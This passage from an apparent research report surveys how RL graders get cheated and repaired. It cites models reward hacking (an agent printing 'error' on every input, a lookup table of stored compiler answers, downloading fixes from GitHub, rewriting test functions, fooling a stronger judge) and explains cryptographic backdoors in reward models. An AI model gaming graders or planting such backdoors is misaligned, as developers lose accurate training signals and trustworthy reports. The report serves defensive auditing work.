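The 12.1% also averages very different tasks. It amounts to about 37 successes in 306 attempts, all from 18 tasks. If every task carried the same risk, about 33 tasks would have had at least one success. A buyer would want to see results for each task, since a few graders remained easy to cheat while most resisted all three attempts.

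Repeated attacks found flaws that a single round missed. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated grader, then repaired it once, with the same gates. Opus 5 still succeeded in 24.5% of attempts without help, twice the rate after repeated repairs. Repeated repairs brought the rate to 18.3% after two rounds, 13.1% after five and 12.1% after 15, so most of the improvement came early. When Opus 5 could see the code, its success rate was still falling at the last round.

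Results on other tasks were mixed. On 155 automatically generated terminal tasks, Opus 5's success rate without help fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. On 53 tasks that asked for faster programs for graphics chips, it fell from 93.1% to zero, but it was still 81.1% when Opus 5 could see the code.

Repairs on Terminal-Bench cost an estimated $1.45 of model use per task, although this estimate leaves out some model calls. Even several times that amount would be small compared with the $200 to $2,000 that buyers reportedly pay for a task.

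### Repairs that reject correct work

A repair can lower the attack success rate by making the grader reject more solutions of every kind, including honest ones. The earlier version of the method in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate from 39.2% to 16.7% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, but the share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. On one task, the fixer added a test that compared the solution's intermediate calculations with the reference. The test blocked a way to fake the result, but it also rejected valid solutions that used a different method.

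In their experiment with programs for graphics chips, the researchers saved money by checking each repair only against the reference solution. The fixer blocked a standard way of loading custom code, which the task instructions recommended but the reference solution didn't use. The final grader rejected every attack, but also every honest solution from two strong models. After the researchers showed the fixer that honest solutions were failing, it relaxed the grader. Honest solutions then passed 92% to 98% of the time, and the attacks still failed.

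This is why the newer version has gates for correct work. When Zeng and colleagues switched off all three, Opus 5's honest success fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Testing a grader on stored solutions isn't always enough. On an image classification task, a repaired grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one that needed a file the grader no longer received. The fixer restored the file and kept the new checks.

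Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. Zhong and colleagues mention one in which the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. From where the grader runs, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. A buyer can only drop such a task or redesign the environment to record the evidence needed for grading.

The two versions also show how much a failure rate can depend on counting. Both describe what appears to be the same audit, with three attacking models and 3,632 confirmed cheats. Zhong and colleagues report that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were hackable, while Zeng and colleagues report 409 of 1,860 (22%). All of the difference in hackable tasks comes from the Terminal-Bench family, where the same task can appear in several collections, so it may reflect how duplicates were matched. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the number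 of hackable tasks rose from 13 of 89 to 47.

### Checking whether a repair works

If a model writes a test to block an exploit, the buyer can check it with two runs. The reference solution must pass the new test, and the exploit must fail it. Rajan found that of the 105 tests written by Claude Sonnet 4 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed the reference solution. One of them required a function to do the opposite of what its documentation described. Graders that included these 65 tests would have rejected correct work.

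Asking a model whether a repair works is a poor substitute for running it. Rajan had a model judge whether each test would block its exploit, and 92 of its verdicts were yes. Running the code could settle 61 of these, and 30 of those 61 were wrong. In 14 cases the reference solution failed the test, and in the other 16 both the reference solution and the exploit passed it.

In the cleanest comparison, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Eight tasks are too few for a reliable success rate, and newer models may write better tests, but the gap shows how misleading the judge's verdicts could be. The first version of the audit relied on such verdicts and counted nine repairs out of 11.

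The software that checks repairs can also have bugs. In Rajan's experiments, two programs went wrong without reporting an error. One looked up exploits in a file that a later run had replaced, so some of the repairs targeted the wrong patches. The other applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and then ran the tests anyway.

With these problems fixed, the two-run check worked on a larger scale. Rajan found 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data and produced a working test for 290 of them. Each test rejects the patch it was written for, but another wrong patch may still pass. Similarly, a program that stores the expected answers still passes the median grader after the buyer adds an even-length list.

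Rubrics are harder to check this way because a research report can't be run like a program. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a similar loop in which a model writes a poor response that satisfies the rubric, and a repair counts only if it lowers that response's score, but someone still has to decide that the response is poor. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), an attacking model reads a rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible, and a separate check compares the answer with a fixed set of constraints. Claude Opus both writes the answers and checks them, so the attacker and the checker may share some blind spots.

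### What a clean attack report means

Suppose a seller reports that a strong model attacked a grader three times and failed each time. If p is the model's chance of success per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the calculation used for spot checks of labels gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^3 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

So the model might still succeed in up to 63% of attempts. The shortcut 3 ÷ n doesn't work for such a small sample, since it gives 100%. If the true success rate were 30%, about a third of graders would withstand three attacks by luck.

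This affects one of the main results from Zeng and colleagues. Across their three sets of tasks, Opus 5 could initially cheat on 295 tasks without help. After the repairs, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. The low average success rate suggests that most of these graders are now much harder to cheat than the 63% bound implies, but three attempts are too few to identify which ones.

To bring the bound for one grader down to 5%, a buyer would need 59 failed attempts. Even 5% may be too high for training. If a policy had a 5% chance of cheating the grader on each attempt, 56% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one undeserved reward.

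A policy may be much less inclined to cheat than an attacker told to cheat. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. During reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to exploit them unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers then trained four models directly on examples of cheating. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, two of the four, each found about 35% of the new kinds of exploit. When not asked, GPT-OSS cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%.

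An attack therefore measures whether a model can cheat a grader, but a policy with the same ability might never start cheating. A successful attack is still worth acting on for a buyer, because it provides a specific wrong solution that the grader accepts. The buyer learns less from a failed attack, and what they learn depends on the attacker. Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker from the same generation as the policy is unlikely to miss exploits that the policy would find, because models with similar training tend to find similar ones.

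A useful report would name the attacking model, the number of attempts on each task, whether the model could see the tests or the reference solution, and how the researchers confirmed that an accepted solution was wrong. For example, it might state that Claude Opus 5 failed in all 59 attempts to cheat a grader whose code it couldn't see. That supports an upper bound of 5% on Opus 5's success rate under those conditions, but gives no bound for a later model or one that can read the code. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that flaws that were harmless when a benchmark came out can become exploitable as agents improve. A buyer who trains a stronger model on the same task therefore needs to repeat the attack with a stronger attacker.

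## Can a grader be proved correct?

A proof can often show that a grader meets its written specification, but no proof can show that the specification matches what the buyer wanted.

Suppose the three-list median grader's specification is to accept any function that returns 2, 6 and 7 for the three test lists. Anyone can confirm that the grader meets this specification by reading three lines of code. But the buyer wanted a function that returns the median of every list, and the grader accepts one that fails on lists of even length.

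A more general specification can have gaps too. Under one common definition, a median is any number such that at least half of the values are no larger and at least half are no smaller. Every number from 2 to 3 fits this definition for the list 1, 2, 3, 10. Someone could therefore give a valid proof that the faulty function, which returns 3 for this list, meets the definition for every list, and the buyer would still get 3 instead of 2.5.

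The same gap has affected training. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark that asked models to find a logical rule behind some labelled examples. Its grader checked only whether the submitted rule gave the right labels. After training, one model listed the labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks instead of finding a rule. The grader had no bug in the usual sense, because it checked exactly what its specification required.

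### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can take any grader and any specification and always report correctly whether they match. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 about properties of what a program computes, rather than how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it.

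The theorem also limits the median grader itself, since returning the median of every list is a property of this kind. Suppose a perfect grader existed that always reached a verdict and was always right. Anyone could then use it to find out whether some other program ever finishes, by submitting this function:

```
def t(numbers):
    other_program()
    return median(numbers)
```

`t` returns the correct median of every list if the other program finishes, and never returns anything if that program runs forever. So the grader's verdict on `t` would show whether the other program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for all programs, so the perfect grader can't exist.

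But the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every program, and a person can still prove a particular program correct. For example, the reference solution for the median task first sorts the list. If the length n is odd, it returns the element at position n // 2 (counting from zero), which has equally many elements before and after it and is therefore the middle one. If n is even, it returns the average of the elements at positions n // 2 − 1 and n // 2, which are the two middle ones. This argument covers every non-empty list, provided that the sorting function works and the arithmetic is exact.

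A grader can also avoid the problem by rejecting some correct work. For example, it could reject any program that the policy submits without a valid proof that the program meets the specification. If the proof checker worked, the grader would never accept a program that violated the specification, but it would reject correct programs that the policy couldn't prove correct.

When there are finitely many inputs and each run has a time limit, a tester can in principle try every input, but there are often too many. There are 10^20 lists of ten whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a computer that tested a million a second would need about 3 million years. A proof can cover every input at once, but it can only show that the grader meets a specification someone has written down.

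### Formal mathematics is the best case

Mathematicians who use the programming language Lean write theorems and proofs as code, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks the proofs. If the task is to prove a given Lean statement, the kernel is about as trustworthy as a grader gets. But someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel doesn't check the translation.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and found many translation errors. Here are four of them, some of which the benchmarks' developers have since corrected:

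| Original problem | Fault in the Lean version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the midpoints between 997 points include at least 1,991 different points | Doesn't say that the 997 points are different | False, since all 997 could be the same point |
| Prove an inequality about triangles and find when the two sides are equal | Leaves out the second part | Easier than the original |
| Show that one set of whole numbers contains another | Uses a number type in which 1 − 4 = 0 | False, although the original is true |
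| Prove a fact about an infinite word that repeats every N letters and has no shorter period | Counts zero as a shorter period | No word qualifies, so the proof is trivial |

In the last case, every word repeats after zero letters, so the assumptions contradict each other. Any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so a model could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

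The audit's checking programs produced 4,833 findings, but most are warnings that may be harmless. For example, 1,518 point to a possible division by zero, which Lean defines as zero. Only 398 findings come with a machine-checked certificate of a fault. Of these, 208 are in one benchmark, ProverBench, apparently because many of its problems were written as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The audit also covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks and counted repeated problems separately, so neither total is an error rate.

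Faults in a problem's statement can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two models 20 problems with proven faults, and neither model solved any because the statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores, and repairing a set of them lowered the models' scores. In training, an unprovable statement normally gives every attempt a zero and teaches the policy nothing, while a weak one rewards it for proving an easier theorem.

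The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a search command called `apply?` could make Lean report success without the kernel checking the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. If a statement is unprovable, an attempt that relies on the bug might be the only one in its group to pass, and would then get a very large advantage.

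Asking a language model to compare each statement with the original problem helps, but someone has to review the results. On 92 problems chosen for their known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Translating automatically during grading is also risky. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them, and about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

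Another way to test a specification is to work out what it implies in simple cases. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes instructions for an AI audit that suggest checking special cases of definitions and trying to prove or disprove special cases of theorems. For the median, a buyer could try to prove from the specification that the answer for 1, 2, 3, 10 must be 2.5. The loose definition fails this test because it also allows 2 and 3. Like a gold question, though, the test helps only if someone picks a case that exposes the gap.

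Software engineers have long faced the same difficulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system kernel that its developers proved correct, whose specification needed many revisions to match the intended behaviour. That effort may make sense for an operating system that people will use for years, but it is harder to justify for a training task that sells for a few hundred dollars.

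### Giving the grader less to read

A designer can limit the inputs a grader allows instead of proving that it handles every possible one. For example, if the maths grader that accepts a list of every number from 0 to 999 instead accepted only a single whole number in that range, it would reject the list. A computer could then check the grader's verdict on all 1,000 possible answers to each question.

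Such a check covers only the range tested. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a maths checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Someone who had tested every answer up to 999 would have missed this.

Strict formats also make graders reject correct work. According to the same survey, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one set of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the most common causes of these wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting or notation. Repairing these errors raised a trained model's final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

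Narrow answers are also easier to guess. The grader for a yes-or-no question is trivial to check, but a policy that guesses at random earns the reward half the time.

For the median task, the designer could replace free programming with a form. The software sorts the list, and the policy chooses two positions to average for lists of odd length and two for lists of even length. If each choice comes from a menu of five (first, just before the middle, middle, just after the middle, last), there are 5^4 = 625 possible submissions. Someone could work out in advance which of them are correct, and the grader would then always be right. But the form gives away most of the solution, because it supplies the sort and separates odd lengths from even ones. It also prevents the policy from submitting a faster method that avoids a full sort.

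Isolated grading also limits the input, but the repair experiments showed that it can reject a correct solution that needs a file the grader doesn't receive.

Such limits defeat the purpose of some tasks. A buyer can reduce a research report to ten multiple-choice questions about its findings, but the grader then can't reward a clear argument or a discovery that the questions didn't anticipate. A conversation with an angry customer presents the same problem. A developer who wants to train these skills has to accept a grader that reads free text.

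### Hidden backdoors in trained graders

Proving a reward model correct is much harder, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of weights and its only specification may be the labels it learned from. Someone who trains a reward model for a buyer could also plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's verdict by slightly changing the input.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that buyers can't detect some backdoors in the models they buy. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company can tell any customer how to change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it. The seller of a grader could make similarly small changes to a failing attempt so that it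 passes.

How much such a proof guarantees depends on what the buyer can inspect. A buyer with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while one with white-box access sees the complete model, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a white-box inspector can do everything a black-box one can, so a backdoor that survives white-box inspection is better hidden.

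The black-box backdoor works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The malicious trainer adds a signature check to the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's verdict. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the buyer would have to forge a signature. Forgery is infeasible if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. A white-box inspector might notice the signature check in the code, but still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

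The white-box backdoors work only on certain simple networks with one hidden layer. In one type, the hidden layer calculates cosines using random weights, and training adjusts only how the network combines the cosines. The malicious trainer uses the normal algorithm and data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and so reverses the verdict. Telling these weights from normal ones is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which are also the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A second construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

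These results concern a malicious author, whereas most known grader flaws look like accidents, such as a missing test or a loose tolerance. Cryptography doesn't hide accidental flaws, so tests and attacks may find them. The signature backdoor is also unlikely to cause reward hacking by itself, because a policy in training only submits attempts and receives scores, and it has no realistic chance of producing a valid signature without the key.

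### Later attacks and defences

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the cosine backdoor can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than those made with the key. The key therefore gives its owner no real advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a backdoor for deeper networks that is harder to detect. It lets the trainer turn any input into a very different one that gets nearly the same output, so a bad attempt could score almost as well as a good one. The backdoored and honest networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. Honest networks contain such pairs of inputs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The method requires a first layer of fixed random weights and limits on the later layers, so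 it doesn't apply directly to the language models used as graders. Bogdanov and colleagues cite other researchers' extension to language models, which they describe as far from practical.

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with many values of u and taking the majority answer almost always gives the correct sum. Corrupting the answer for one particular x and y doesn't help an attacker, because the user hardly ever asks the program to add that pair.

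This works because addition has a simple structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results when the correct outputs are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Nobody has shown that the quality of a research report has that kind of structure.

Another defence is to check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the defender sees the model and one input and must decide whether the input triggers a backdoor. The attacker must be able to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen input while changing the model's output on very few others. If the model belongs to a class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, the defender can use the model's outputs on ordinary inputs to predict its output on the input being checked.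 A mismatch between the predicted and actual outputs suggests a backdoor. However, the paper also proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for programs in general, even ones of moderate size.

The buyer is in a better position if the seller supplied only labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples can't protect it with cryptography. If training can learn the backdoor's secret rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both failed when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

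The defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get. The proof also doesn't cover the 2022 backdoors, which a trainer plants through the random numbers used in training or directly in the model. A buyer who distrusts a seller is therefore safer buying labels and training a reward model in-house than buying a finished one.

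## Can a grader be checked while a model trains on it?

A developer can check a grader during training by regularly sending attempts it has just rewarded to an oracle, a trusted but expensive judge, to decide whether they are correct. These audits miss any hack that the oracle also judges correct. In small experiments, they have cut reward hacking to almost nothing, but only when the oracle judged enough attempts and the penalty for the hacks it caught was large enough.

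During training, the developer can sample the attempts that the grader is rewarding, just as the bicycle company samples the photos it will use. A buyer who checks the grader before training doesn't have those attempts. But each sample contains attempts only from the policy at that point in training, so the developer has to repeat the check as the policy changes.

### Checking results instead of the program

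Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed something similar for ordinary software in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Instead of proving that a program is right for every input, the user runs a second program, a checker, on each result. Apart from a small chance of error, the checker must meet two conditions:

- If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts its result.
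- If the program's result for this input is wrong, the checker reports a bug.

If this result is right but the program has bugs elsewhere, either verdict is allowed.

A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s fits this definition. It tests whether a matrix C is the product of two others, A and B, by drawing a random column r of zeros and ones and comparing A × (B × r) with C × r. The two always match if C is correct and differ at least half the time if it is wrong, so 20 draws miss an error less than once in a million cases.

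Checking the product of two large matrices takes much less work than multiplying them again, so the user can check every result. By contrast, an oracle that can properly judge a bug fix or a research report usually takes more work to run than the grader, since otherwise the developer would use the oracle as the grader. The developer therefore checks only a sample, which estimates the grader's error rate on the policy's current work but doesn't show whether the grader scored any particular attempt outside the sample correctly.

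### How many attempts to audit

Auditing a random sample of rewarded attempts involves the same arithmetic as spot-checking labels. If 5% of rewarded attempts are hacks, 59 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if only 0.1% are, the same chance requires about 3,000 audits. Even a 0.1% rate can be a serious problem. If 1,000 tasks each supply the same number of rewarded attempts, it could mean that every rewarded attempt at one task is a hack.

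A hack that spreads is easier to catch than one that stays rare. Suppose a hack starts at 0.1% of rewarded attempts and doubles its share every ten training steps, and the developer audits 59 rewarded attempts at the start and after each doubling. By the end of the sixth round, after 354 audits, the developer has a 98% chance of having found the hack, which still makes up only 3.2% of rewarded attempts.

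The oracle's own mistakes limit the usefulness of these audits. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct attempts, auditing 59 correct attempts will produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time. With 3,000 audits and a true hack rate of 0.1%, the developer would get about 30 false alarms and three real hacks, so someone has to look at each flagged attempt before changing the grader.

The audit rounds also have to be close together. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), hacks made up about a quarter of all attempts after 80 steps of unaudited training in one experiment and after 32 in another, so an audit every 100 steps would have come too late.

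Auditing rewarded attempts can't reveal correct work that the grader rejects. To find it, the developer has to sample rejected attempts, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They send a random share of the answers that a rule-based maths checker rejects to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 200 of 512 answers, and the model finds three correct answers among 31 of the 312 rejected ones. That suggests about 30 correct answers among all 312. If the 200 accepted answers are also correct, the checker rejects 30 of 230 correct answers, or 13%.

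Cai and colleagues then use this rate, f, to adjust training. Each accepted answer gets a weight of f and each rejected one a weight of f − 1. A correct answer has a probability of 1 − f of being accepted, so its average weight is

(1 − f) × f + f × (f − 1) = 0

Wrong answers get a negative average weight as long as the checker is better than chance, so training pushes the model away from them and, on average, leaves correct answers alone. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected certain formats. Corrections of this kind gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points when the errors came from real graders. The formula assumes that errors are random, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested it on false positives that the model can exploit.

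### Using an oracle on some training steps

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional access to an oracle could protect training from the faults they had planted in the grader. The oracle, an exact program, scored the attempts on every tenth or every second step, and the faulty grader scored them on the other steps.

With faults that had made accuracy level off too early, using the oracle on every tenth step was mostly enough to keep accuracy rising, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. With a fault that had destroyed the model's accuracy, the same schedule only slightly delayed the collapse, and preventing it required the oracle on every second step. In a run of 500 steps with 256 attempts per step, using the oracle on every tenth step requires 12,800 verdicts, and using it on every second step requires 64,000.

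In most cases, the models kept using the trick that fooled the faulty grader but learned to combine it with correct working. That grader's false positive rate still rose to 1. Because it then gave every attempt full marks, the model learned nothing from it, and all further progress came from the oracle's steps. A developer who looked only at the final accuracy might conclude that the grader was fine, although it no longer distinguished this model's right answers from its wrong ones.

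### Spending a limited audit budget

Li and colleagues looked for a more efficient way to use the oracle. They trained small Qwen models on two sets of coding tasks with known loopholes. In the LeetCode set, the model could supply its own version of the function that runs the tests. In Countdown-Code, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could change the target instead. The oracle was the full test suite for the first set and a direct check of the arithmetic for the second. Hacks already made up about a quarter of attempts when the audits began, and each run lasted another 40 steps.

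The developer first has to decide what score a caught hack should get. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and a group of 16 attempts contains four hacks and 12 failures. Under DeepSeek's formula, the advantages depend on how the developer treats the hacks:

| Score for the four hacks | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not caught) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 (treated as failures) | 0 | 0 |
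| −1 (penalised) | −1.73 | +0.58 |

If the hacks are scored as failures, all 16 scores in this group are the same, so the group neither reinforces nor discourages hacking. Hacks that the oracle didn't see still earn a reward in other groups. Scoring the hacks in this group −1 instead exactly reverses the push toward them.

The other decision is which attempts to send to the oracle. Li and colleagues start with the groups that have the fewest passes, because a hack, like the number list in the maths example, is rewarded most when few other attempts pass. If a pass is equally likely to be a hack in any group, checking the only pass among 16 attempts corrects nearly seven times as much as checking one of 12 passes.

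The table shows LeetCode results, with scores converted to the same scale. The first row gives the result of a single run, and the others give ranges over three runs.

| Attempts the oracle judged | Score for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| A third of passes, picked individually at random | −1 | 45.6% to 55.8% |
| A third of passes, in whole groups picked at random | −1 | 36.3% to 51.7% |
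| A third of passes, groups with fewest passes first | −1 | 0% to 0.2% |
| All passes | 0 | 1.4% to 21.1% |
| All passes | −1 | 0% |

If the oracle catches a third of hacks, a hack scores 1 in two thirds of cases and −1 in the rest. The average of 1/3 is still better than the score for failing, which helps explain why random audits failed. A larger penalty may not help when the oracle judges whole groups. If every pass in a group is a hack, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so the developer would have to audit more than half of such groups to stop rewarding hacking on average.

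Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also took fewer verdicts, about 1,350 per run compared with about 2,600 for random groups, because the budget was a third of all passes and there were fewer passes once the hacks had disappeared. But the method needs a minimum budget. Hacks fell below 0.3% in both runs when the oracle judged 20% of passes, but stayed above 40% in both runs when it judged 10%.

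In one run with a 10% budget and a much heavier penalty, hacks fell to 2.0% after about 20 steps but returned to 10.2% by the end. When the researchers continued the run, the rate reached 44.9% within ten more steps. A developer who audited only around step 20 would have thought the problem was solved.

Choosing attempts this way helps correct the policy but gives a poor estimate of the share of passes that are hacks. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the passes that the targeted audits checked were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% in random groups. The random figure is the better estimate, so a developer who wants to know the rate also needs a random sample.

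Statisticians often correct for a partial sample by giving each sampled item more weight. Li and colleagues tried this in Countdown-Code, where the oracle judged a random 28% of passes. They scaled up the penalty for each hack it caught to account for the ones it missed. Hacks nearly disappeared, but the models' solve rate on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than with targeted audits. Auditing every pass gave results within about two points of the targeted audits, which needed only 28% as many verdicts. This suggests that noise from a few very large penalties lowered the solve rate.

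An oracle that checks only whether the answer is correct can also miss how often a model tries to cheat. With random audits on LeetCode, models tried to cheat by defining their own test function in 84% to 95% of attempts at the end of training, but at most about half were hacks in the strict sense. The rest either solved the problem anyway or failed. On the easiest third of new problems, 98.6% of these models' responses defined their own tests but only 1.9% were hacks, compared with 31.8% on the hardest third. An audit of easy problems would therefore have found few hacks, even though the models tried to cheat almost every time.

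The oracles in these experiments took few resources to run and were assumed to be always right. The models had 3 or 4 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether hacking returns in longer runs. Their results suggest that which attempts are audited and what penalty is applied can matter more than the number of audits. The 20% budget may not be enough for other tasks.

### Audits in a large training run

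Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe audits on a much larger scale in *Avalon-M1*. At the company General Reasoning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents on tasks from 147 environments. They had audited the environments before the run but still made 305 fixes to 114 of them during it. Many fixed crashes and broken tasks, but the largest category was information leaks. Sixty environments revealed some form of the reference answer to the model, for example in the feedback on a failed attempt.

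Every one to three days, they extracted records from 10,000 to 100,000 sessions and looked for warning signs, such as agents reading the grader's files or downloading from code-hosting sites. They also looked for large clusters of sessions with identical scores. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did. They confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

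One task was to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Of 225 sessions, 53 scored exactly 28.74, which was 75% of the best honest score. The identical scores exposed a gap in the task, because an agent could get 28.74 by printing "error" for every input.

In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler. The designers had expected some agents to store the answers for the practice programs, so the grader also used copies with different variable names and spacing. One agent got past this by storing the answers in a table and ignoring names and spacing when it looked them up. The table worked for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. When the researchers changed the programs in other ways, such as adding redundant brackets, the table failed on 98.6% of them.

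When the researchers closed one loophole, agents often found another. In one set of tasks based on public code, the researchers removed the later versions that contained the fix. In the next audit, agents in 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the code or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers then blocked specific addresses rather than all internet access, because some tasks required legitimate downloads.

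Zarov and colleagues conclude that the policy's attempts are the most thorough audit, since many types of flaw were first found there, not in code review. This is useful evidence from a run of realistic size, but they report on their own work and didn't train a second model without audits for comparison. Their audits also looked for known warning signs and extreme scores, so they could easily have missed hacks with ordinary scores and no suspicious commands. The audits therefore can't show how many hacks went unnoticed.

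### Does a grader become less accurate during training?

Some graders become less accurate as a policy trains. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak language model graded medical answers against a rubric. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger grader showed no such trend.

Rewards can become less accurate quickly when a model grades itself. In another run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward depended on whether an answer matched the majority of the model's own answers. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

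Graders with fixed tests may be more stable. The share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed in Zhang's runs with the MBPP tests. Gupta and Joshi consider drift a hypothesis for graders that use a reference answer, because the main evidence for it comes from other kinds of grader. They recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own attempts at the start and end of training, and reporting an oracle's scores alongside the rewards.

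### When the policy fools the oracle too

If an audit's verdict changes the reward, it becomes part of the grader. Suppose 5% of rewarded attempts are hacks that only the original grader misses, and 0.01% are hacks that the oracle used for auditing misses too. If the developer penalises every hack the oracle catches, the first kind disappears, but the second keeps its full reward and can become more common during training without any audit detecting it.

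A policy may learn to fool a judge even if that judge never supplies a reward. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained policies with language models as graders and used a stronger "gold" judge to evaluate the policies. Those trained with ordinary graders learned to hack the graders. When the graders could reason before giving a verdict, the policy's outputs also fooled the gold judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. A stronger judge of the same kind may therefore not be independent enough to check the grader.

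Retraining the judge on the tricks it missed makes it harder to fool, but not impossible. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which retraining cut the average number of false positives in a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had happened without retraining. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

A better judge also can't correct a bad rubric. In the medical experiment, judges that didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts, even when the strong judge had supplied the rewards. To catch this, an auditor has to judge whether the answers are good without looking at the rubric, because applying the same rubric more carefully would miss it.

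It therefore makes sense to use two oracles. One can correct rewards during training. The other, perhaps a few experts who read random attempts, should never affect rewards. If the first reports almost no hacks and the second still finds many, the policy has probably learned to fool the first. The developer will still use the experts' findings to decide when to stop training or which version of the model to keep. This also favours versions that fool the experts, but choosing among ten versions selects for that much less strongly than training on millions of rewards would.

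### What a sale could cover

The buyer of a grader has the trained policy's attempts, and the seller usually doesn't. The seller can attack the grader or train its own model on the task, but the buyer's model may find different flaws. The most informative check therefore happens after delivery, when the buyer may already have accepted the task and paid for it.

Some buyers already do part of this work by testing whether purchased data improves their models. Zarov and colleagues found and repaired flaws themselves while their model was training, but a contract could divide the work differently. The table's middle column describes what researchers and developers have done, and the right-hand column contains proposals.

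| Subject | Documented practice | Possible contract term |
|---|---|---|
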